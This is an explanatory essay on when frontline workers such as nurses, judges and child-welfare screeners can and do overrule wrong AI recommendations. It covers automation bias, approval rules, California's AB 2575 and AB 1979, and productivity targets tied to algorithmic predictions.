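# Professional hierarchy and who overrules an AI recommendation

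## What has to happen before a wrong recommendation is overruled

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, partly to catch what technical safeguards miss.

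The person overseeing an AI recommendation often has little power. Hospital software sends its warnings to nurses, and a benefits agency's risk score goes to a caseworker. A frontline worker is whoever is dealing with the patient, aircraft, client or case when a recommendation arrives. A recommendation is any algorithmic output that indicates what a worker should do or believe about a case, including a score, an alert or a drafted order. Whether the worker can overrule a wrong recommendation depends on both their judgment and their place in the organisation. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

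### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Hilke Schellmann's February 2026 Scientific American article, *AI enters the exam room*, describes such a case. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. Following protocol, the charge nurse, who coordinates the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

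Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that her body might not be able to clear the usual large volume of fluid, which could then collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument stepped in and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume.

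This is Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson said they could not comment on the specific case, and that the hospital regards AI as a tool that supports but does not supersede its care teams' judgment. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the article as the only report and gives no date beyond "a few years" before publication. Schellmann does not report whether the woman had sepsis. The flag may have been right about the infection while the standard order that followed was wrong for her kidneys. Whether or not she had sepsis, Hart faced an instruction that software had set off and somebody had to stop.

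### Noticing, permission, entitlement and being heard

Hart first had to notice the danger. Gaube and colleagues divide this step into whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it, and whether they interpret it correctly. The catheter was visible to anyone at the bedside, Hart looked, and he knew what fluid does to a patient with failing kidneys. Someone who read only the alert would have had no reason to object. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. The worker with the least authority can therefore have the best evidence.

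Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence, is the best-known reason people fail at this step. In a commission error, the person follows a recommendation that other available evidence contradicts, as Hart would have done had he seen the catheter and hung the fluids because of the alert. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. The 2017 experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both. Correct alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert about a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without the software.

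Overruling a recommendation also requires permission. Job rules, system settings and laws determine who has it, and some workers may reject a recommendation only with someone else's approval. Hart says he could decline to start the fluids, but only a physician could order the dopamine.

People who are permitted to overrule a recommendation do not always do so. Entitlement to overrule is a worker's belief that rejecting a recommendation is part of their role and that others will treat it as legitimate. Wachter (2005), in *Low on the Totem Pole*, discusses a case that did not involve software, in which a medical student watched a colleague insert a urinary catheter into a child without sterile preparation before heart surgery. The student was surprised, but supposed that practice might differ for children and said nothing. Wachter attributes the silence both to the student's doubt about his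 own knowledge and to his position at the bottom of a steep authority gradient, which is the difference in rank or perceived power between people who work together. These causes are hard for an observer to tell apart, because a junior person has good reason to think that the senior one knows better.

Paperwork can also make workers feel less entitled to override a recommendation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that overseers who must file a report after each override may hold back when they think they lack a good explanation. Workers with a strong hunch they can't explain would be the most likely to defer.

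Finally, somebody has to listen. Safety researchers call raising a concern about a hazard "safety voice" and the response of the person who hears it "safety listening". The charge nurse heard Hart's warning and repeated the order. Schellmann writes that Hart's objection landed, at least in the moment, "as defiance". The medical student did not speak up until three days after the operation, by which time the child had a fever and an infected urine culture. Two senior doctors responded without thanking him. One told him he should not have raised the concern on the ward round, where the family might overhear, and the other told him he should have raised it at the time.

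Sterz and colleagues treat this last step as part of "causal power", their term for the overseer's ability to make a real difference. They count a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default as the same defect, a "pseudo-option". The grouping is fair in terms of outcomes, but nobody can fix a charge nurse's response the way an engineer can fix a button.

Different steps can fail and leave the same record. One nurse gives the fluids because she looked only at the alert. Another sees the catheter and objects, but gives them because the charge nurse insists. Both charts show that staff followed the recommendation. Training in the software's limits might help the first nurse but would not help the second.

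### Four ways to disagree

Overriding a recommendation means acting against it or stopping it from taking effect. Challenging it means only saying that it may be wrong, which a person can do without the power to override it. Escalating means passing a challenge to someone with more authority. Hart challenged the order when he gave his warning. He overrode it by refusing to start the drip himself, although the charge nurse could presumably have asked someone else to do it. In Schellmann's account, neither nurse called the physician, and the escalation happened because a doctor was close enough to hear.

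Hart could also have agreed and then been slow to find the fluids. Ignoring or working around a recommendation without telling anyone may protect the current patient, but it means nobody corrects the protocol for the next dialysis patient or can check whether the worker was right.

Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, suspect that covert overriding increases when psychological safety is low, meaning that team members do not share a belief that they can speak up without being punished. They surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital and sorted them into three groups. About four in ten had balanced trust in AI, just under a third resisted it, and just over a quarter tended to over-trust it. Nurses who resisted AI reported the weakest psychological safety and the strongest intention to override, the opposite of what one would expect if fear simply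 made people obey. But the survey recorded stated intentions at one point in time and did not track actual overrides, so the idea that these nurses would override covertly remains a conjecture.

### The chain as arithmetic

A wrong recommendation gets stopped only if every step succeeds, so the chances multiply. Take some invented figures. A worker notices 60% of the system's errors, acts on half of those, and prevails in 70% of the attempts. "Acts" covers both permission and entitlement, and "prevails" covers being heard. The share of errors stopped is then

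0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.21, or 21%.

Nearly four in five errors get through, although no single step looks hopeless. If better training and clearer displays raised noticing to 90%, the share of errors stopped would rise to 31.5%. Raising willingness to act to 90% instead would bring the share to 37.8%, and raising the success rate of attempts to 90% would bring it to 27%. Because the three rates are multiplied together, the share stopped grows in proportion to the improvement in any one of them, so raising the lowest rate to a given level always stops the most errors. Even a worker who noticed every error would stop only 35% of them if the other two rates stayed the same.

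In practice, the steps are unlikely to be independent. Wachter describes how a pilot who snaps at a junior colleague for raising a concern becomes much less likely to hear similar concerns later. If the same pattern holds here, workers who are listened to less would also become less willing to speak up. If both figures halved, to 35% and 25%, the worker would stop about 5% of errors, even with the same eyesight and training. A worker who expects to lose every argument may also check less carefully, though that is harder to measure.

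### When the override is the mistake

All this assumes the worker is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, distinguishes over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A step that reduces one can increase the other.

People can die when operators accept a wrong output and when they fail to act on a correct one. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot system misclassified coalition aircraft as threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a human operator had confirmed the engagement. In 1988, the Navy's AEGIS system, aboard the USS Vincennes, correctly identified an ascending civilian airliner. The crew, under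 extreme stress, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. They seem to have misread the system more than they defied it, so this is not a clear case of an override, but it shows that a correct output and a crew trained to put human judgment first do not guarantee a correct decision.

Bail courts provide a better test because judges are allowed to overrule a recommendation, have every reason to feel entitled to, and need nobody's agreement, so only the quality of their judgment varies. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in one American city who received an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release each defendant before trial. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2024 summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges rejected 12% of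 the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if each judge had released the same share of defendants, starting with those the algorithm rated least risky. Actual misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than that estimate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance.

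The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked, which is roughly what Hart did with the catheter. In a survey, they put weight on factors such as substance abuse and the ability to pay bail. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by events unrelated to the case, such as another defendant's arrest for a serious violent felony while on release.

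To extend the invented figures to this case, suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 1,000 are wrong. The worker suspects 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the 9,000 correct ones. Suppose too that rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a good decision, rejecting a correct one always leads to a bad decision, and all bad decisions are equally harmful.

| | Wrong recommendations stopped | Correct recommendations rejected | Bad decisions in total |
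|---|---|---|---|
| Worker always complies | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Starting figures (60%, 50%, 70%) | 210 | 315 | 1,105 |
| Willingness to act rises to 90% | 378 | 567 | 1,189 |
| Noticing rises to 90%, false suspicions unchanged | 315 | 315 | 1,000 |
| Colleagues accept 90% of sound challenges and 30% of mistaken ones | 270 | 135 | 865 |

Greater willingness to act, which earlier seemed the most useful thing to improve, now makes matters worse because it increases correct and mistaken overrides in the same proportion. Whether more overriding is safer depends heavily on how often the system errs. If half of its recommendations were wrong, the same worker, at the starting figures, would stop 1,050 wrong recommendations and reject only 175 correct ones, and greater willingness to act would help.

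In the last row of the table, the listener weighs a challenge on its merits and so acts as a second filter, which allows workers to speak up on weaker suspicions. A mistaken challenge usually does little harm. Wachter imagines a ward clerk who delays an operation by ten minutes to confirm that the right patient is going to theatre, and finds nothing wrong. He asks whether her colleagues would thank her or snigger. When he asked an audience of 1,000 at a patient safety conference how many worked in institutions that would pass this test, about five people raised their hands.

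Workers know they can err by either accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation. *Community Health Nurses' Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada* (Betkus, Banner and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 202 nurses who answered the question in a 2023 survey, 77.7% were concerned about their professional accountability if they accepted a wrong AI recommendation, and 73.8% if they dismissed a correct one. The law may not ease such concerns. On 30 September 2026 California's governor vetoed a bill that addressed protection for clinicians who override decision support, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a clinician's essay.

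In Hart's case, noticing the problem depended partly on role, and the later steps depended partly on knowledge. He saw the catheter because his job put him at the bedside, and the charge nurse needed clinical knowledge to tell a sound objection from mere stubbornness. Evidence is needed to establish which steps depend on rank, role and liability, and which on knowledge. The answer determines whether a hospital or an airline should spend its money on training the worker, rewriting the rules, or changing how the people above respond.

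## Who is permitted to override, and whose approval they need

In the Nevada emergency department, Adam Hart could refuse to start the fluids, but only a physician could order a different treatment. Employers decide who can override an AI recommendation through protocols, job descriptions and software settings, and most of these rules fall into four types.

Where workers can override freely, the decision is theirs, as with the bail judges. Some employers also ask for a written reason, which managers can check later but which can deter a worker with a sound hunch. Others require a superior's approval, so the worker has to find and persuade a superior while the patient or client waits. Some allow no override. A nurse who cannot change a risk score can still challenge it or escalate, but the score stands until someone else changes it.

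It also matters whether a recommendation takes effect when nobody responds to it. If it does, a wrong one goes through when a worker is too busy or too nervous to object. Requiring a person to accept each recommendation first prevents this, but it also delays correct ones, which can be dangerous when the patient has sepsis. In 2026 California's legislature passed a bill of this kind, SB 903, which would have let software score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting to the breadth of its restrictions, including the requirement for direct approval of routine screening decisions, as Nonalgorithmic reports.

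### A blood test at UC Davis

Lisa Bannon's June 2023 Wall Street Journal article, *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, describes an approval rule at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She believed the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce blood counts like those of an infection. The hospital's protocol called for a blood test. Beebe said she needed a doctor's approval to depart from the protocol and risked discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the patient did not have sepsis.

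Beebe had noticed the error and knew its cause, but she could not stop the test without approval, and the threat of discipline gave her a reason not to ask for it. These were separate rules, so a hospital could drop either one and keep the other.

The hospital's rule is easier to defend than it sounds. An unnecessary blood test costs money and carries a small risk of infection, which matters more in a cancer patient, but a missed case of sepsis can kill. A hospital might reasonably make the test easy to order and hard to refuse, and accept that nurses will sometimes do tests they know are unnecessary. The same reasoning would not apply to Hart's patient, because the recommended treatment was itself dangerous. An approval rule could therefore depend on how much harm the recommended action can do, and let nurses withhold a risky treatment while they wait for a doctor.

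Beebe was also a representative of the California Nurses Association, a union that campaigns on AI in hospitals. Her account shows how one nurse understood the rules, but not how often doctors at UC Davis refused such requests or whether the hospital disciplined anyone for a mistaken override.

### Counting the nurses who cannot override

The main figures on how common such rules are come from a 2023 survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, the national union that the California association is affiliated with. Bannon reports that 24% of the nurses had received a prompt from an algorithm to do something they believed was against a patient's interests. Of that group, 17% said they could override the decision, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they could not override it.

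The percentages are based on about 250 nurses, because only those who had encountered a bad recommendation answered the question. The share who "could not override" is 31%, or 65% if it includes nurses who, like Beebe, needed permission.

The union surveyed about 2,300 members in 2024, and secondary accounts of the results conflict in a similar way. One reports that 29% of nurses could not override AI, and another that most could not. Each figure is hard to interpret without knowing which nurses it counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 920 of the 2,300 nurses worked with one tool and 29% of those could not override it. That would be 267 nurses, or about 12% of everyone surveyed. For a different tool in the same survey, the share who could not override it could easily be a majority.

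Both surveys may also be biased, whichever denominator is used. A union that opposes much of this technology asked the questions, the 2024 respondents were its own members, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The answers are good evidence that all of these arrangements exist in American hospitals, but poor evidence of how common each one is. They also record what nurses believe the rules are, not what the written policies say. That belief may matter more than the policy to a nurse at the bedside, but a hospital would need to know both to decide whether to rewrite the policy or explain it.

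### Approval in Allegheny County

Child-welfare hotlines provide better data on what workers do under an approval rule. Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports suspected abuse or neglect. The tool uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20, and children it rates as more likely to end up in care get higher scores. A call screener considers the score alongside the caller's allegations and recommends whether to send an investigator. The highest scores trigger an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

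Hotline workers disagreed with the tool's risk scores about a third of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University research cited in the Associated Press article *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022). That figure covers calls across the range of scores, so it includes both cases that staff could decide themselves and cases that needed a supervisor's approval.

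*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a software fault to test whether staff disagreed with the tool more often when its scores were wrong. For a time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so the score shown to screeners was sometimes higher or lower than the model should have produced. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those displayed. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even for the high scores that needed a supervisor's approval to override.

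So requiring approval does not necessarily stop people from challenging a score. But the researchers counted a score as wrong when it differed from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, and a correctly calculated score can still be a bad guide to a particular child. They also did not compare the rule with letting screeners in the same office override scores without approval. Some screeners may have doubted a score but decided it was not worth raising with the supervisor, and the case records would not show this.

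Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of the county's decisions. If the county had always followed the tool, the gap between its investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, but with the staff's decisions it was 9. The workers said in interviews that they weighed the whole situation and corrected for what the score left out. The effect on predictive accuracy was more mixed, so the narrower gap does not prove that each override was right.

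Approval may work better here than it did for Beebe because the screener and the supervisor belong to the same agency, do related work and routinely talk over calls. Beebe had to interrupt a member of a more powerful profession to argue about a diagnosis. Hotline staff also usually have longer to decide than a nurse whose patient may be septic. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by changing the rule in one of the two places.

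### California's attempt to create a right

An employer that lets workers override AI recommendations can later withdraw that permission, so unions have asked legislators to write the power to override into law. Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced California's AB 2575 in February 2026, and the California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation co-sponsored it. *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes Ortega's argument that employers press health workers to defer to AI systems and that the workers then face blame when the recommendations fail.

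The final text of *AB 2575* (GovBuddy, 2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against someone providing direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," a clinical decision support system. The bill defined such a system as AI that produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output to aid clinical decisions. Protecting only overrides would have given workers a reason to reject doubtful recommendations just to be safe, while protecting only reliance would have given them a reason to accept such recommendations. Protecting both would at least have let workers decide based on their view of the patient.

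The protection would have applied only within a worker's scope of practice, meaning the tasks and decisions that a licensed professional may lawfully undertake. Under the bill, a nurse could have rejected an alert, but the alert being wrong would not have allowed the nurse to prescribe a different drug. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies.

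The duty to follow policies could have cancelled the right to override, because a hospital could have written a policy of always following the software's output. The drafters therefore added that a policy requiring a worker to "accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding" an output did not count as one of these duties.

That sentence's effect on a rule like the one Beebe described is less clear. A nurse could argue that requiring a doctor's approval bars nurses from overriding until the doctor agrees. The hospital could reply that its sepsis protocol is an ordinary clinical procedure, which the alert merely starts, and that cancelling a test is a doctor's decision anyway. The bill did not mention approval rules, so a court or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who would have enforced the bill, would have had to decide.

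A separate clause of AB 2575 dealt with lawsuits over patient injuries. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that someone else's later act was a "superseding cause", one that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The clause would have stopped anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical AI system from using a health worker's failure to override it as this defense. California law already prevents AI developers and users from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. That gives companies more reason to blame the health worker who was supposed to be supervising the system, and the clause was meant to prevent that too.

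Under the clause, defendants could still have offered evidence that other people, including the worker, were at fault, and that they themselves had taken reasonable precautions, such as warning the hospital about the system's limits. A developer could therefore have tried to shift much of the blame to a nurse, but could not have used her silence to get out of the case entirely. The clause also did not apply to malpractice claims against individual licensed carers, so a doctor sued for malpractice after choosing the tool for a private practice could still have argued that the nurse should have stopped it.

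The bill lost several provisions in the legislature. The table compares the April version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, with the June version in LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) and the final text.

| | April 2026 | June 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Employers may not retaliate over an override or compliance | Employers may not retaliate *solely* over an override or reliance | As in June, plus a longer list of duties that workers keep |
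| Policies that require deference | No mention | No mention | Do not count as a duty |
| Information for workers | Detailed notice about each tool, including that workers may override it | A list of tools and summary information on request | None |
| Technology in place of professional judgment | Employers may not use it | No ban | No ban |

In April the bill would have required employers to tell staff about the right to override when they were hired and again before a new tool arrived. By August it no longer required this notice. Workers who have never heard of the right are unlikely to feel entitled to use it, so the bill would have protected mainly those who knew the law or had a union to explain it to them.

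The bill failed in the Senate on 28 August, with 18 votes in favour, 10 against and 12 senators not voting, according to LegiScan. Three days later both chambers approved an amended version, the Assembly by 51 to 16. Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, and it did not become law.

### The case against the bill

A coalition of hospitals, health plans, life-science companies and physicians' groups opposed the bill. Their letter to the Senate, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), warns that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority to override" without review or supervision. The coalition argued that clinicians already have full oversight of their patients' care. It feared that a hospital could be held liable for responding to a worker's mistake with discipline or peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's decisions. It also said that compliance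 costs would fall hardest on hospitals that serve poor patients.

Part of this criticism was out of date by the time the bill reached Newsom. The coalition wrote on 18 August, before the last three sets of amendments, and its complaint about burdensome paperwork concerned disclosure rules that were no longer in the final text. "Unrestrained" was also too strong, because the bill left the standard of care in place and an employer could have defended a penalty by showing that it had another reason.

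The worry about bad overrides is more serious. Suppose a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert, the patient dies, and the hospital wants to discipline her for poor clinical judgment. Her poor judgment was the override itself, so it is unclear whether the penalty is "based solely" on the override. The hospital would say that she failed to meet the standard of care, and she would say that she used her professional judgment, but both would be describing the same decision. The bail study suggests that such cases may not be rare. An employer has to be able to find out which staff are overriding badly and do something about it.

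In his veto message, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, Newsom objected that the bill would leave the Labor Commissioner to decide questions of clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The drafters had tried to address this by stating in the final text that the commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and that the commissioner's finding would not settle a malpractice case or action against a licence. But the commissioner could hardly avoid forming some view of a nurse's care when deciding whether a hospital had punished her for overriding the AI or for harming a patient. A panel of clinicians could have considered that question first, though this would have added time and expense.

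The veto message does not mention the clause on superseding causes, which did not involve the Labor Commissioner. Developers and hospitals had their own reasons to dislike that clause. They can fairly argue that someone who sells or installs an aid for professionals should not be liable for every mistake a professional makes. But a developer also benefits from selling the system as safe because a nurse will check it. If a nurse's failure to reject a recommendation ends the developer's liability, the developer has less reason to find out whether nurses can actually reject one.

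### What California enacted instead

Newsom signed AB 1979 on the day of the veto. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals, acting within their scope of practice, can exercise independent judgment when a decision support system informs a patient's care. The hospitals had objected to an earlier version that simply required them to "ensure" independent judgment. The California Hospital Association, in an alert to Assembly members, called that duty unenforceable because it fell on the hospital, while the judgment belonged to the clinician. The association became neutral once the wording was softened, as it records in *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026).

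The hospitals' objection reflects a real difference between the two bills. AB 1979 requires the institution to make it possible for workers to use their judgment, while AB 2575 would have let workers file a complaint if the institution punished them for using it. A hospital might comply with AB 1979 through a written policy and a training course, and a nurse who lost her preferred shifts after an override would still need some other law to protect her.

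The politicians also had different people in mind for the final call. The Governor of California's official announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), lists the health measures under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call", although the law also covers other licensed professionals. Ortega had said in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that most Californians want "their nurse—not a robot—making the final call". In a dispute like Hart's or Beebe's, the doctor would have the last word under the first slogan and the nurse under the second. The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed AB 2575, but the coalition's letter cites safety, cost and liability and does not mention doctors' authority over nurses.

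The unions did better outside health care. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills they had prioritized. One of the new laws prohibits employers from relying only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. That may help a worker whom software has marked down for too many overrides, but it does not restrain a manager who marks the worker down for the same reason without using AI.

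A federal bill, the Right to Override Act (S. 2997), reached the US Senate in October 2025. Nurses in Pittsburgh turned to collective bargaining, with a contract in autumn 2026. A contract binds only the employer that signs it, but American unions usually enforce their contracts through a grievance procedure, in which a representative argues the worker's case and an outside arbitrator may decide it. A worker who is afraid of her manager could find this easier than filing a complaint alone with a state agency.

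### A formal right and an informal penalty

AB 2575 might not have covered Hart even if he had worked in California with the bill in force. He disputed the charge nurse's instruction, not the software's flag. If the hospital had disciplined him, it could have said it was for disobeying a colleague in charge. His lawyer would have had to show that the charge nurse was passing on the software's recommendation. Most recommendations reach junior staff this way, through someone senior who has already accepted them.

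The bill would have offered even less protection to a worker who can challenge a recommendation but not override it. Its text mentioned overriding a recommendation and relying on it, but not questioning it or asking permission to depart from it. Someone in Beebe's position who asks a doctor for approval, is refused and draws the blood has not overridden the recommendation. An older California law, section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code, protects hospital staff who complain about the quality of care. If a hospital knows of a complaint and treats the worker badly within 120 days of the complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the hospital proves otherwise. AB 2575 contained no such presumption, so a worker would have found it harder to show that an override was the sole reason for the bad treatment.

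That burden matters because many penalties leave little evidence. A manager who resents a nurse's override can give her worse shifts, describe her as difficult in an appraisal, or stop asking her opinion. Each has an innocent explanation, and few people would complain to the Labor Commissioner about a bad rota. The word "solely" would again have helped the employer, since a manager can nearly always find a second reason for the treatment.

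A formal right could still change what happens before anyone is penalized. A nurse who can point to a law is asking the charge nurse to respect a rule, which is easier than asking her to back down. The charge nurse can also let the objection stand without seeming to have lost control of the shift. A hospital that may have to defend how it treats people who override has a reason to train managers and record why it disciplined someone. These effects depend on people knowing about the right and seeing others use it safely.

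Nobody has measured how much of this would happen in practice. In the Allegheny studies, staff overrode recommendations under an approval rule without any special legal protection, while Beebe complied at a hospital where, by her own account, approval was available. A useful test would introduce a protected right to override in some hospital units before others, then count overrides, sound challenges and mistaken challenges. Without counting the mistaken challenges, a hospital could not tell whether the right had made nurses more willing to raise good objections or merely more willing to reject the software.

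## How targets, monitoring and professional standing shape discretion

A nurse can be allowed to override a recommendation and still have little discretion, the freedom to decide how to handle a case. Her manager may allow fifteen minutes per patient, or count how often she departs from the software, and either makes it harder for her to use her right to override. Sociologists were studying this kind of control decades before hospitals bought sepsis alerts, and they found that the technology itself determines less about how much discretion workers have than one might expect.

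### One scanner in two hospitals

In the early 1980s, two community hospitals in Massachusetts installed identical CT scanners. Stephen Barley, an organisational sociologist, observed both radiology departments to learn how the scanners would change relations between radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, and technologists, the lower-ranking staff who produce them. He published the comparison in 1986 as *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*.

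At the hospital he called Suburban, the technologists knew more about the scanner than some of the radiologists did. Radiologists had to ask their juniors questions, and the technologists tried to teach without seeming to, which embarrassed both groups. The radiologists began to stay in their offices, and the technologists ran routine scans on their own judgment. At Urban, the radiologists gave detailed orders, reversed them and sometimes took over the controls. Technologists who expected to be corrected asked for instructions even on routine points, which made them seem to need them. Suburban's technologists ended up with much more independence than Urban's.

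The comparison suggests that a sense of entitlement to overrule might come from daily interactions with senior colleagues. A technologist whose seniors correct her every day learns that the decision is not hers, even if her job description allows her to make it. This is limited evidence about AI recommendations, because a scanner does not recommend a treatment, and two hospitals are too few to show how common each pattern is.

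Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) examines managers' authority through fieldwork in pulp mills and offices. Computers that automate a job also record it in detail, and Zuboff coined the verb "informate" for this effect. Mill operators who had judged pulp by touch and smell moved to control rooms, where they worked from figures. A company could let operators use those figures to make more of the decisions, which threatened managers' claim to know best, or reserve the figures for managers who wanted to check up on the operators. Zuboff compared the second use to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. She found that workers under this kind of scrutiny began conforming in advance to what they thought the record should show.

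### Judges, journalists and radiologists

Some professionals can disregard an algorithm without consequence. Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), an ethnography of criminal courts and web newsrooms, compares occupations of very different standing. Judges and prosecutors have legal training and formal authority, while web journalists need no licence and work for companies that depend on traffic. Christin found that the two groups nevertheless behaved in similar ways. Courts had bought software to score defendants' risk and newsrooms had bought software to count readers, but both kinds influenced daily work less than their promoters had intended. People dragged their feet, gamed the systems or openly criticised them.

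A risk score describes the defendant, so a judge can disregard it without lowering any score of her own. Traffic figures, however, describe a journalist's own articles, and an editor can use them to judge the journalist. This gives the journalist a reason to care about the figures even if she thinks they are a poor guide to good reporting.

Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). The state had introduced a tool that estimated a convicted person's risk of reoffending. Judges were free to ignore it, and they overwhelmingly did. Some called it useless or a waste of time. After years of protest, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool so much that it did little more than suggest when a judge should seek further information. Counties also had different habits about ordering background reports before sentencing,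 and officials had done a poor job of telling judges about the tool. Pruss attributes the judges' response to these factors rather than to professional pride or a dislike of machines.

Radiologists have a harder choice when a tool disagrees with them and gives no reasons. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied three departments of a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first opinion and left the radiologist less certain. Only the lung-cancer specialists consistently took the results into account. They had developed ways of questioning a result by comparing it with what they knew and could see. Radiologists who looked for breast cancer or assessed bone age had no such routine and did not use the AI's results in their final judgments.

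So a profession can keep the final say and still benefit little from the software, even from its correct warnings. The bail judges described earlier mostly did worse when they overrode their algorithm. Questioning a result also takes time, so a hospital that cut the minutes allowed per scan could remove much of the lung specialists' practical discretion without changing their authority.

### The one per cent target at naviHealth

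Case managers at naviHealth, an American company, were held accountable for the number of days by which patients' stays differed from an algorithm's estimate. The company manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the public insurance for older and disabled people. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated the company using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

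NaviHealth's staff were already using the tool when UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought the company in May 2020. Former employees said they had used it as a guide, and several had found it helpful. After the purchase, they said, managers treated the predicted discharge date as a target and questioned people who missed it. As in the hospitals Barley studied, people using the same technology had different amounts of discretion, although naviHealth was also hiring fast and standardising its training at the time.

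In 2022 the company told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the software projected. For 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. It calculated the margin across all of a manager's patients, so if the software projected 100 days in total for ten patients, their combined stays had to be less than 101 days.

One manager STAT interviewed had a caseload of 27 patients. If the software predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days, and a 1% margin would allow 4.6 extra days across the whole caseload. LeadingAge, a group that represents nursing homes, described a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the predicted discharge date. One such patient would exceed the margin by about 11 days, and to stay within it the manager would need the other 26 to leave a combined 11 days early.

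In principle long and short stays should balance out, but a single caseload is too small for that. Suppose that the predictions are right on average and that actual stays vary around them independently, with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). The standard deviation of the total for 27 patients is then

8 × √27 ≈ 42 days,

or nine times the margin. A manager who kept every patient for exactly as long as they needed would miss the target nearly half the time through bad luck. With 400 patients she would still miss it about a third of the time. Leaning towards early discharge would be the obvious way to protect herself.

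A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target drew on company-wide data, was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth denied that it gave employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. Former case managers said supervisors cared intensely about the length-of-stay figure. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company dismissed her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay goal, and for filing documents late. She blamed the lateness on her caseload. Managers also made staff log every conversation about discharge and audited the logs, which left less time to make the case for a longer stay.

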